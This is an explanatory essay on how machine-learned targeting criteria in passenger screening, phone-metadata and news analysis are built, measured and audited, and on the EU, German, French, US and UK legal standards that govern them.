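# Auditing and governing machine-learned targeting criteria in intelligence and security systems

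## What targeting criteria are and how a machine comes to learn them

Targeting criteria are the conditions under which an intelligence or security agency selects a person, device, place or news report for further attention, surveillance or action. A customs officer who opens the bags of everyone arriving from a particular airport applies a targeting criterion. So does an analyst who asks for the records of every phone that called a certain number. Both could write down their criterion, or at least explain it to a judge.

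Agencies now also use machine learning, in which a computer derives the criteria from past examples. The agency ends up with a file of numbers instead of written criteria. *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* (Berman, 2018) lists the Automated Targeting System among the American uses. US Customs and Border Protection uses this system to give risk scores to cargo, vehicles and people crossing the land border. Berman adds that any public list must be incomplete because the government does not disclose many such programs.

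### A rule that a person can read

Airlines that fly between the European Union and other countries send their booking data (passenger name records, or PNR) to a national screening office, the Passenger Information Unit. The unit compares the bookings with watch lists and also with "pre-determined criteria", the EU law term for criteria that someone fixed before checking passenger data against them. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020) gives an example: a passenger who travels on a route that drug traffickers commonly use, bought the ticket at the last moment and paid in cash. A programmer could write it in one line:

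*Flag if the route is on the list, and the booking came fewer than N days before departure, and the passenger paid in cash.*

The Commission's example leaves the list and the value of N open, so somebody has to choose them. The rule is then complete, and anyone can see any faults it has and argue with it. For example, they could object that some people pay cash to fly to funerals at short notice, and that the rule could flag them. An auditor can count how many passengers a year would match, or make up a booking and work out by hand whether it matches.

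Data can inform even a rule like this. The European Commission describes units that analyse passenger records and find that traffickers favour a certain route, but a person still turns that finding into a new targeting rule. Berman separates searches in which an analyst brings the hypothesis (list everyone who has travelled to Afghanistan since 2001) from those in which the computer develops the hypothesis and the analyst cannot predict what will emerge. Machine learning belongs to the second kind. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in military software, from the intricate hand-made decision trees of 1970s decision support systems to systems that developers increasingly train on large volumes of data.

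### From data to flag

Suppose a border agency wants to replace the cash-ticket rule with a learned one. Someone must first choose the data. The annex to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), the law behind the EU system, lists what a booking may contain, including the reservation date, all forms of payment information, the travel agent and the complete itinerary. Passengers supply much of this themselves, and nobody verifies it. Joining the bookings to other records is also difficult. Berman asks whether a computer will match "H. J. Potter" in one database to "Potter, Harry J." in another, and recalls the US government's long struggle to merge twelve watch lists from nine agencies.

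The next component is the set of features, the measured properties that the model receives as input. A booking has no field for "last-minute", so an engineer creates that feature by subtracting the reservation date from the travel date. The engineer also records cash as 1 and a card as 0. Information left out of the input cannot affect the score directly, but deliberately excluding it may not remove its influence, because other features can stand in for it. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards points out in *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the distance from a passenger's home to the airport can hold clues to ethnicity or religion. Large neural networks can build intermediate features from raw records, but people still choose those records.

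The agency then needs labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, here "smuggler" or "not a smuggler". The developers must judge whether "smuggler" requires a conviction, or whether a packet in the suitcase or even an informer's tip is enough. Most past passengers walked through without a search. If the developers label all of them "not a smuggler", they mislabel the smugglers who weren't caught, and training then lowers the scores of people who resemble those smugglers.

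Real targets may also be too few to learn from. Berman contrasts terrorism with credit card fraud, which provides plenty of examples because criminals misuse about ten million of America's nine hundred million cards every year. She reports that many scholars think the record of terrorist attacks is too small and too varied to support a valid predictive model.

Training is the step that no person does by hand. In the simplest kind of model, each feature has a weight, and the score is a weighted sum:

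*score = w₁ × (days between booking and departure) + w₂ × (paid in cash) + w₃ × (earlier trips on this route) + …*

The training program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a score for each past passenger, compares it with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. A neural network stacks many layers of these weighted sums, each feeding the next, and after training there may be no single weight that represents cash or lateness. The procedure picks up correlations whether or not they make sense. Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, imagines a model that links terrorism to a combination of late booking, internet searches about planes, frequent visits to the airport toilet and messages in a certain language.

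Developers hold back some labelled cases as a test set, to check whether the model works on people who were not in the training data. Several models may pass this test and still make different mistakes. Berman gives the example of two models that are each right in 98% of cases but wrong about different people. The programmer who chooses between them also decides which people are misclassified.

The finished model gives each new passenger a score. Someone sets a threshold, and a score above it produces a flag, which marks the case for attention. The training data do not determine where the threshold should be. An agency with enough staff to search 200 passengers a day has an obvious reason to choose a threshold that produces about 200 flags a day, whatever the scores mean. An analyst then reviews each flag and decides whether to act. EU law requires this individual review.

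Later outcomes should supply new labels, but they often go unreported. The European Commission found that police and other authorities in some member states gave Passenger Information Units little feedback on the passengers whose data they had received. The authorities cited confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. In one country, they thought they had no legal basis for reporting back on individual cases. A unit without this feedback has to guess its labels or do without them. If labels come back only for flagged people, the system's flags shape its next round of training data, creating a feedback loop.

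The claim that no human specified the criteria is true of the weights, but people chose the labels, the features and the threshold. An auditor can ask who made each of these choices, when and why.

Some systems use unsupervised learning, in which the program sorts unlabeled data into groups of similar cases and people decide whether a group means anything. Berman notes that this leaves no test set for verifying predictions, so a unit that treats "passengers who resemble one another" as a warning sign has no measured accuracy to show an auditor.

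### Counting the mistakes

Take 1,000 travellers, of whom 10 are smugglers. The system flags 107 people:

| | Smugglers | Other travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of real targets in the population examined (10 in 1,000, or 1%). The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system flags (99 in 990, or 10%). The miss rate is the share of real targets that the system fails to flag (2 in 10, or 20%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets (8 in 107, or about 7.5%).

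An official could say this system is wrong about only one in ten innocent travellers, while a defence lawyer could say it is wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it flags. Both are correct because they divide by different totals, so readers of an agency's report need to know which total the agency used for its "false positive rate". Accuracy is an even worse guide. The system gets 899 of the 1,000 travellers right, or 89.9%, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 99%. Berman gives the example of a database of one hundred people that includes one terrorist, where a model that clears everyone is 99% accurate but useless.

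The base rate in passenger screening is far lower than 1%. *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula, Verfassungsblog, 2023) describes how searching for a very small number of offenders among hundreds of millions of annual passengers can make large numbers of false matches "a mathematical near-certainty".

### The same steps with phone records and news

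The same pipeline can be applied to telephone networks. An agency might hold a month of call metadata, which records who called whom, when, from where and for how long, but not what was said. An engineer represents the records as a graph in which each phone is a point and a line joins any two phones that had a call between them. The cell towers each phone used give a rough track of its movements. Features might include the number of different contacts, the share of calls made at night, the number of towers used in a week and the number of steps in the graph to a known selector (an identifier, such as a phone number or email address, that an agency uses to search or collect communications). The phones of a few known couriers are labelled "courier". The model scores every other phone, and analysts receive the top 500. The US National Security Agency's SKYNET experiment worked in roughly this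 way on mobile-phone data from Pakistan.

This case differs from the airport in two ways. The system flags a phone, so someone must still establish who carries it. A person's score can also rise even if their behavior doesn't change, for example when a cousin's number is added to the list of selectors and shortens the person's distance to a selector in the graph.

In a news pipeline, the cases are reports. Software collects articles, tries to merge those that cover the same incident, and turns each incident into a record of who did what to whom, where and when. A ranking model then scores the events by their likely interest to an analyst. It may have been trained on labels taken from the articles that analysts opened or cited in the past. People chose the outlets, the languages and the categories of event. The number of items on the screen acts as a threshold, even though nobody may have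 intended it as one. If the screen shows twenty items, the twenty-first is in effect not flagged. Errors in early steps also affect later ones. For example, if the software fails to merge the articles, one protest covered by forty outlets can look like forty protests.

Commercial products mix learned and written parts. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, in which language software parses text feeds for hostile actors, locations and intent. Palantir claims that the platform can also notify users when the conditions in rules they write are met. An auditor who reads a rule like "alert me when a hostile group gathers near the border" sees only part of the criterion, because a trained model classifies the group as hostile.

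### A criterion in plain words

Large language models, which train on vast amounts of text and can follow written instructions, take this mixture further. An analyst can type "flag any report that suggests preparations for an attack on a port" and have the model answer yes or no for each incoming article. This appears to bring back the readable rule, since a court can inspect the analyst's sentence.

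The sentence leaves more open to interpretation than the cash-ticket rule did, because any two clerks would agree on whether a passenger paid in cash. Whether an article about stolen harbour plans or one about an angry dockworkers' meeting "suggests preparations" depends on criteria in the model's weights, which were learned from training data that the agency probably never saw. The supplier now makes most of the decisions about training, while the agency chooses the model, the wording and any examples included in the instruction. If the supplier swaps in a newer model, the flags can change even though the instruction stays the same, so an auditor cannot tell from the wording alone which criteria applied on a given day.

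### Frozen, retrained and self-updating systems

A machine-learning system can be frozen, meaning that its developers trained it once, validated it, and have not changed its weights since. Such a system does not change with each new case, although people often expect that of a system that "learns." Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, compares training to taking a snapshot. An auditor who tests a frozen model on Monday can expect the same booking to get the same score on Friday. The weakness of a frozen model is that it becomes outdated as smugglers change their routes.

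A periodically retrained system gets a new version of its model every few weeks or months, trained on newer data and labels, and the model does not change in between. Each version has its own criteria, so a clean report on one is weak evidence about the next. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, warn that fast retraining can make a model obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it. In principle, the agency can address this because it controls the schedule and can hold back a new version until someone has run it and the old one on the same cases.

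A self-updating system changes its own weights while in use, without a person approving the change. Wood and Rebera observe that when a system can rewrite its program during operation, nobody can later be certain what code was running. Unless the agency kept dated copies, a traveller who complains in June about a search in March may find that the criteria behind it no longer exist. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that "pre-determined" criteria exclude systems that can modify themselves without human intervention or review. Thönnes and Vavoula, writing on Verfassungsblog, call the scope of this ban debatable.

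### Why nobody can see inside

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy. Owners keep their systems hidden for commercial reasons or, in intelligence agencies, so that targets cannot learn to evade them. The second is lack of expertise, since most people, including most judges, cannot read code or statistics. The third is the model's complexity, which makes it opaque even to experts, because a calculation spread over millions of weights does not translate into reasons a person could follow.

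Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity need different remedies, and one cannot replace another. Secrecy calls for legal power to demand access, and lack of expertise calls for hiring technical staff or training the staff an oversight body already has. Complexity calls for methods that probe the model's behaviour, or for a simpler model from the start. A committee that obtains a neural network by court order still needs an engineer to examine it and methods for probing it. Those methods are no use to a researcher who cannot get access to the system.

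It is debatable how hard opacity is to overcome. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually every system trained on large datasets is opaque in practice, because it has too many weights to go through, and in principle, because no human is in a position to understand it. They use "in principle" rather broadly, since it covers mathematics that nobody has worked out yet. They accept that small models can be transparent, and Berman notes that a decision tree, one common type of model, works like a flow chart for a game of twenty questions. Some of the opacity is therefore a design decision. An agency that chose a neural network over a decision tree should be able to show how much precision it gained.

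### What an audit is and who can perform one

An audit is a systematic examination of whether a system meets a stated standard, using evidence that a second examiner could check. The standard may be a statute, an error rate or the agency's own policy. Without a standard, the examiner can only describe the system. The auditor should not have built the system or have a budget that depends on its success.

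Agency inspectors and data protection officers can audit from inside, usually with the best access and the least independence. Oversight bodies (courts, commissions, inspectors and parliamentary committees with legal power to examine an agency) are more independent and can compel answers. Researchers and journalists lack this power, so they must work from leaks, published statistics or a system they build to resemble the real one. In the EU passenger system, the European Commission reported in 2020 that every Passenger Information Unit but one had appointed a data protection officer. The Court of Justice has since required that these officers and the national supervisory authorities have access to the content of the criteria.

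The content of the cash-ticket rule is one line of text. An officer who asked for the content of a learned system and received only the file of weights would have the criteria but no way to judge them. To judge them, the officer also needs the feature list, the training data with an account of where each label came from, the test results, the history of the threshold, and a working copy of the model to test with invented passengers.

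## Which legal standard the criteria must meet

Whether an officer can demand all of that depends on the country and the kind of data. Courts and legislators control targeting criteria in roughly two ways. For the EU's passenger system, judges have set requirements for the criteria themselves and given officials a right to read them, so an auditor of a passenger unit can check whether a criterion is lawful. Under the main American law on foreign surveillance, a court approves an agency's procedures, and an analyst then chooses each target and has to justify the choice, so an auditor mostly checks whether the analyst followed the procedures.

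### The EU court's rules for passenger criteria

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the national law implementing the PNR Directive. The Constitutional Court sent questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which answered them in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains*. The CJEU upheld the directive, but only by interpreting many of its provisions narrowly.

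In paragraph 194, the judges held that the word "pre-determined" rules out AI in self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review" the assessment process, and in particular the criteria and their weighting. Paragraph 195 adds a concern about opacity. If nobody can work out why a program flagged a passenger, the official reviewing the flag and anyone checking that the processing was lawful have little to examine. The passenger may also lose her right to an effective remedy, because she can hardly show that a match was discriminatory when no one knows what produced it.

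Suppose the cash-ticket rule flags a woman who is flying to a funeral. The reviewer sees a late booking, a cash payment and a listed route, and can look for an innocent explanation of each. If a neural network instead gives her a score of 0.83, the reviewer can still search her booking for something suspicious, but what he finds may not have affected the score.

Paragraphs 197 to 201 deal with the content of the criteria. The directive forbids criteria based on a person's race, ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The CJEU held that this ban also covers indirect discrimination, so a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage. Because the test concerns results, deleting the "religion" column is not enough to pass it, and the auditor has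 to compare how often the model flags different groups.

That comparison is hard to make, because the same directive forbids units to process passenger data that reveal religion or ethnicity. An auditor could use nationality, which airlines do send, as a rough proxy, or test the criteria on pairs of invented bookings that differ only in the home address. Both methods are indirect, and an agency could fairly dispute what they show.

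The criteria must also single out people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime. Units may consider how people prepare for and make a journey, where the authorities' findings and experience suggest that such conduct points to an offence. A learned pattern can be a poor fit for this standard. For example, the hypothetical model that Gerards described on Verfassungsblog counted visits to the airport toilet, conduct that no investigator's findings connect with terrorism.

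Paragraph 200 requires a unit to take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. The one-line cash-ticket rule doesn't include any exonerating circumstances, so someone would have to add a clause such as "unless the passenger has flown this route every month for years". A weighted sum can include them more easily, because a feature with a negative weight lowers the score. A learned model may therefore come closer to the legal standard than a written rule on this point, provided that training produced such weights.

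Under paragraph 201, units must review the criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce the number of false matches. A unit cannot do this properly if it never learns what happened to the passengers it reported, and the European Commission found in 2020 that many units received little of this information.

Paragraphs 205 to 212 are the most useful to an auditor, because they describe things that either exist in the files or don't. The CJEU required:

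- clear and precise national rules to guide the officials who review flags, and objective review criteria for deciding whether a flag concerns someone who may really be involved in an offence;
- documentation of all processing in the advance assessment, including the human review;
- preference, where applicable, for the result of the human review over the automated one;
- enough explanation of how the criteria and programs work for the passenger to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage;
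- access for the reviewing court, and for the passenger except where State security is under threat, to the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs;
- access for the data protection officer to the criteria and databases, which the national supervisory authority may also investigate.

The judges added in paragraph 204 that a unit must not pass on a flag if reviewers find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion. They said in paragraph 180 that these checks need adequate staff and equipment.

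The Court did not say how much explanation is enough, but a later case about consumer credit gives some idea. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge of the Court, describes an Austrian woman who was refused a ten-euro-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought that the credit agency had to tell her the method, the criteria and their weighting, but did not have to give her the algorithm. If the agency claimed a trade secret, a supervisory authority or court would see the material and decide how much to release. The Court's judgment of February 2025 took a similar view. It concerned the EU's general data protection law, so it doesn't bind passenger units directly, but it suggests that handing over a file of weights would not count as an explanation.

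The ruling also limits the data a unit can use in its checks. Units may compare bookings only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert, and the CJEU rejected a reading that would have allowed "data mining" across the databases of intelligence agencies. Belgium had listed monitoring by its intelligence services among the purposes for which it processed passenger data, but the Court ruled that the directive allows processing only to fight terrorist offences and serious crime. An auditor who finds a feature drawn from some other intelligence database, or a model serving some wider purpose, can therefore object on legal grounds without testing the model's scores.

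### Does the ruling ban machine learning?

In the press release *Court ruling on passenger data*, the European Parliament politician Breyer reads the ruling broadly, saying that no black-box machine-learning algorithms may be used on passengers. Thönnes (2022), in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, replies that "strictly speaking" the Court did not prohibit self-learning algorithms as such. On his reading, it prohibited algorithms that can change their criteria without human intervention or review, algorithms too opaque to allow an effective remedy, or both. Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, finds paragraph 194 of the ruling ambiguous and thinks it probably allows machine learning under very strict conditions.

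The scope of the ban is unclear partly because of its grammar. The judges put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as though the two were the same, and then added a phrase about modifying criteria without human intervention or review. That phrase could simply describe machine learning as the judges understood it, in which case they banned all of it, or it could limit the ban to some systems. The Court took the point from the Advocate General's opinion. *A cautious green light for technology-driven mass surveillance*, an earlier commentary on that opinion, had already left the same question open by saying that it excluded "at least some" machine-learning systems.

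The narrower reading makes better sense of the text. The Court was interpreting the word "pre-determined", and a frozen model's criteria are set before it receives any passenger's data. The words about human intervention or review would also add nothing if every learned system were unlawful. Biltgen repeats the phrase about self-modification in the speech without widening it, although a speech has no legal force.

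Paragraph 195 is still a problem for a frozen neural network, because freezing it does not make it less opaque. A unit that uses one has a good argument under paragraph 194 but would struggle to explain to a passenger why she was stopped. A self-updating system fails on any reading of the two paragraphs, but a frozen decision tree has a reasonable case under both because a reviewer can follow it branch by branch.

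Periodic retraining falls in between, and the answer depends on what counts as review. An official who approves new model weights without running the model has intervened only formally. Thönnes warned that agencies could get around the prohibition "if they just use the right AI systems", and pointed to training methods that mix human intervention with autonomous learning. An auditor should therefore ask what the reviewer compared, on which cases, and whether anyone has ever refused a new version.

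The judges did not consider what happens when a supplier replaces the language model that applies an analyst's written instruction. Human engineers have intervened in that case, but nobody at the unit may have reviewed the new criteria. The rule is meant to keep the process open to the unit's own reviewers and to the courts, so a supplier's update without notice looks hard to defend.

### Two objections to the ruling

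Gerards, on Verfassungsblog, doubts that criteria written by people are any better than machine-learned ones. The Court told units to rely on the authorities' experience, but she points out that the patterns people believe they see can also be stigmatising, so in her view this replaces one risk of discrimination with another. She also sees no reason to assume that human profiling makes fewer mistakes or is more transparent. She puts more trust in the Court's procedural safeguards, but wishes it had also required protection against discrimination in the programming and training.

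An officer's experience can be as hard to inspect as a model's weights. But once the officer turns that experience into a written rule, an auditor can read the rule, even if nobody can reconstruct why the officer believed in it. She cannot read the rule an opaque model applies. In both cases, she can and must count the people selected.

Thönnes and Vavoula, on Verfassungsblog, object that the Court never said how many false matches are too many. The judges knew that human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six matches in 2018 and 2019. They held that this could limit the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the matches had helped identify some dangerous passengers and human review would catch the mistakes. According to Thönnes and Vavoula, someone raised the low base rate at the hearing, but the judgment does not address it. They also complain that the judges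 left the member states to write the rules for human review with little guidance.

An auditor can report a breach if the unit has no written review criteria, but the judgment does not specify a minimum lawful precision. Her strongest argument about errors is the duty to keep the number of wrongly flagged people to a minimum. If a simple change to the threshold or the features would spare thousands of travellers without detecting fewer smugglers, a unit that has not made the change needs to explain why.

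### A flag without reasons

Two other cases in Biltgen's speech show what the Court expects of an official who receives an automated result. In 2006 it ruled against Spain, which had refused entry or a visa to two Algerian men married to Spanish women only because Germany had entered the men in the Schengen Information System, a shared European alert database. The alerts gave no reasons. The Court held that Spain had to find out whether each man posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. The Advocate General had warned that a country that automatically adopts another's alert repeats any illegality behind it.

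The German credit agency SCHUFA tried a different defence in 2023, arguing that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank drew strongly on it, and a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. That case also arose under general data protection law, which does not cover national security. Even so, an intelligence or security agency that defends its model by saying the analyst decides should expect to be asked how often the analyst disagrees with it.

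### Germany: the legislature must limit the analysis

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in two states, Hesse and Hamburg, that allowed police to run automated analysis over personal data already in their files. The headnotes to the judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), state that such analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose data the police process. This right lets people decide, in principle, what others do with information about them. The seriousness of the interference depends partly on how the police first obtained the data. Records from a bugged flat, for example, are subject to stricter limits than records from a traffic accident.

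According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the unconstitutional provisions are those on preventing criminal acts. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reports that the judges wanted police to use the technology only where there is an "identifiable danger". They also said that self-learning software can make an interference more serious.

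The court did not forbid automated data analysis by police. VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police* reports that Hesse had until 30 September 2023 to amend its law, while Hamburg, which had not yet used the technology, lost its provision immediately. The court's president said that states could still create a legal basis for such analysis. Bavaria's interior minister interpreted the ruling as conditional permission. Euro Security (2023) quotes him promising a new law for the Bavarian police's search and analysis system, along with the results of a source code review by the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT.

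A source code review is useful for checking how a program reads data and calculates a score, but it does not establish what criteria the system has learned. If those criteria are in the weights, two systems with identical code can flag entirely different people.

The German standard helps an auditor most in checking how an analysis began. She can ask what danger the police had identified and which records the law let them combine. If the police had identified no particular danger and were looking for unusual people, the search was unlawful, however accurate the model was.

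### Phone metadata and the French algorithms

Passenger units are usually police bodies, but the Biltgen speech also discusses a case that concerns intelligence agencies more directly. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU court examined French and Belgian laws on communications data. It held that automated analysis of every user's metadata is a "particularly serious interference" with privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. A state may order such analysis only when it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and only for a strictly limited period. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order and make a binding decision. The models and criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the agency must check them regularly. A person must re-examine each positive result before anyone acts on it.

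EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but the Court could rule here because the laws imposed duties on telecommunications companies. The Court mostly cannot rule on an agency that taps a cable with its own equipment, though the European Convention on Human Rights still applies.

France has one of the few published regimes written specifically for intelligence algorithms. Since 2015, its Internal Security Code has allowed the government to make telecommunications operators run automated analysis of their network traffic to find connections that may reveal a threat. The law originally covered terrorism, and parliament added foreign interference in 2024. The prime minister authorises each algorithm after an opinion from the CNCTR, the independent commission that oversees French surveillance. If the prime minister overrides an unfavourable opinion, the Council of State, France's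 highest administrative court, must rule before the agency may start, except in an emergency. The algorithm flags connections without identifying anyone, and the agency needs another authorisation to learn who is behind a flag.

The Code gives the CNCTR a say on the detection parameters, which are the targeting criteria, along with permanent and direct access to the processing and the right to be told of every change. The first authorisation lasts two months. To renew it, the agency must report how many identifiers the algorithm flagged and how relevant those flags were. This comes close to a legal duty to measure precision, a duty the EU court never imposed on passenger units.

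The regime was still changing in 2025, when the Constitutional Council struck down part of the provisions on algorithms in a new law against drug trafficking. An auditor looking at an old flag therefore has to find out which version of the Code applied when it was raised. A 2026 report put the number of algorithms in service at six, few enough that the commission could realistically examine each one in depth. But parameters are easy to review only when they are written rules. If a French agency trained a model to find suspicious connections, the commission would have the access it needs but, like everyone else, would be unable to interpret the model's weights.

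### Section 702: a court approves the procedures

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect communications inside the United States when the target is a foreigner abroad, and requires American internet and telephone companies to help. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, explains how this differs from older surveillance orders. In a traditional case, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which mostly works in secret, decides whether there is probable cause that one proposed target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court never sees the individual targets. It approves three sets of procedures after checking them against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

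Targeting procedures govern whom the government may collect intelligence on. Before targeting someone, a National Security Agency (NSA) analyst must conclude from all the circumstances that he is abroad and isn't a "US person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident. She may use the information that first drew her attention to him, anything else the agency knows, and classified tools that help to locate him. If she believes he is abroad but can't establish whether he is a US person, she presumes he isn't. She must then make her own particularised, fact-based judgment that he is a reasonable source of foreign intelligence. The agency checks his location and status again after collection begins, and stops collecting if it finds a mistake.

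Minimisation procedures require agencies to delete irrelevant information about Americans whose messages they collect incidentally, and usually to mask the names in what they keep. Querying procedures govern searches through messages already collected. A query must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, terms that are not too broad and a recorded factual justification. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* calls the FBI's record of complying with its querying rules especially bad, although the agency has since changed its structure and procedures.

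An auditor can draw a sample of targets, read the reasons and check whether the facts support them. But the three sets of procedures, so far as they are public, contain no rule about the quality of a model that suggested those targets.

### What the surveillance court has said about automated tools

The court has released redacted opinions that touch on automation. In 2023 it approved new NSA procedures that define "processing" broadly to include "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information". The agency's querying rules do not apply to processing. However, an action does not count as processing if it presents information for a person to inspect, or if it makes affirmative use of information for investigation, analysis or prevention without a person looking at it.

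According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the judges reasoned that a query is essentially an act of retrieval, and that the privacy problem begins when either a human analyst or an algorithm inspects or uses the results. Their example was an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list with no human involved. They also approved a classified NSA system that automatically extracts smaller datasets from a large one, because analysts still had to submit a proper query to see anything in those smaller datasets.

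In 2024 the court approved a CIA tool on similar grounds. It mines Section 702 data as soon as the data arrive. An analyst has to opt in when she submits a query, and the tool then returns only information related to her search terms. The government has blacked out the technical details, but the Texas note's guess is that both agencies' tools resemble a search engine with a large language model inside. Such software would turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, do the same to the query, and retrieve the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. A search for "explosives" could then find a message about fertiliser and timers.

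European judges find an intrusion at an earlier stage than the American court does. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treats the analysis itself as an interference with everyone whose data go into it. The American court treats unseen processing as a minor matter, and even thought it might protect privacy, because sorting messages by machine spares people a human reader. This difference determines what records an auditor receives. The state has to justify the criteria that drive the analysis if the analysis counts as an intrusion, but if the intrusion starts when an analyst opens a message, the documentation starts only then.

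### Can a score justify a target?

The Texas note describes the two opinions as being about processing and querying. Neither decides whether a model's score can support an analyst's judgment about whom to target.

Suppose a courier-detection model scores a phone at 0.91, above the threshold, and the analyst gives "High courier score" as her reason for flagging it. This is a weak reason under a standard that requires her own particularised, fact-based judgment. It applies to every other phone above the threshold, and if the model performs like the one in the smuggling example, with 8 real targets among 107 flags, most of those phones would not be real targets. It mentions none of the features that describe this phone, such as where it went and whom it called. If the analyst cannot tell which features affected the score, she has also adopted the model's assessment without making her own.

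There is a case for letting the analyst consider the score. Analysts have always worked from leads that are right only some of the time, and informers rarely have a measured error rate. If independent tests showed that six in ten phones scoring above 0.91 belonged to couriers, it would be strange to forbid her to take that into account. The procedures already let her consider the information that prompted her interest, at least when she works out where a person is. A readable model could also list the facts behind the score, such as calls to three known selectors in a week, which she could check.

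The better view is that a score can start an inquiry and carry some weight alongside other evidence, but cannot be the whole justification. An auditor can check whether it was by removing the score from the written reasons. If no other reason remains, the analyst has only reported that the system flagged someone.

### Human observability as a test

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes "human observability" as the test for when an automated tool needs closer legal scrutiny. It argues that private information can do no harm while it stays inside the machine, where nobody can see it. Scrutiny should increase once the tool shows the information to a person or causes something that people can observe, such as an entry on a no-fly list. The note builds on work by the law professor Orin Kerr, who also ties privacy to what people observe. Kerr left AI-based queries out of his analysis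 because of the black-box problem. The note argues that this exclusion is unnecessary because the test depends only on what enters and leaves the box.

The note also argues that the court's rulings keep AI systems from running queries on their own. Each query needs a factual justification before anyone accesses the database, and according to the note, current systems probably could not supply one without first seeing the protected data. This obstacle looks too weak to support the conclusion, because a language model with access to an analyst's case file could write a plausible justification in seconds without opening the database. If the law is to keep a person in charge of queries, it will need an explicit rule requiring one.

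The observability test is easy to apply and fits the court's opinions, but it does not cover the stage where learned criteria have the most effect. In a hypothetical case, software labels ten million stored messages on arrival and marks some as "probable courier", but nobody sees the labels. Weeks later an analyst submits a proper query, and the tool puts forty labelled messages at the top of her screen. She chose the search terms and wrote down a reason, but the labels determined which messages she read. Under the observability test, the labelling needed no special scrutiny when it took place, and the review of her query covers her purpose and search terms. An inaccurate or biased label could pass through both stages without anyone testing it.

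Section 702 lapses unless Congress periodically renews it. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the Senate rejected a three-year renewal in spring 2026, and Congress then passed a 45-day extension that moved the expiry date to 12 June 2026. For any collection after that date, an auditor must first check whether a later extension covers it. The law's transitional provisions also let surveillance continue under a yearly certification already in effect when the statute lapses. The reform with the most support during the debate, a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, would change little about the design of automated tools.

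### AI laws that stop at national security

The new laws on artificial intelligence mostly do not fill these gaps. The EU's AI Act excludes systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public agency or a private company. But if a security service shares its model with the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act covers that use. The Act classes many police and border systems as high-risk and will require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for them, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

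The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that includes most European countries, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Countries that join the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. The convention does not cover national defence. The standard for a European intelligence agency therefore remains the older human rights treaties and the national surveillance statute.

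In the United Kingdom, the governing statute is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which covers interception, access to communications data, hacking by the state and the use of large personal datasets. For the most intrusive powers, a minister issues a warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it. A warrant for bulk collection must state the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the material, and they may select items only when necessary and proportionate. A 2024 amending act created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, which an agency might use to train a model. An inspector can ask whether the agency lawfully held its training data and whether a search served a stated purpose, but the Act has no separate test for criteria that a model learned from those data.

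American executive rules are less stable, because a president can change them without Congress. Executive Order 12333, from 1981, still sets the basic terms for intelligence activities, especially collection outside the United States. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, the order requires agencies to use the least intrusive feasible methods against US persons and to follow guidelines that the attorney general has approved. Executive Order 14086, from 2022, extends many of the safeguards to people from qualifying foreign countries, but neither order was written with learned criteria in mind.

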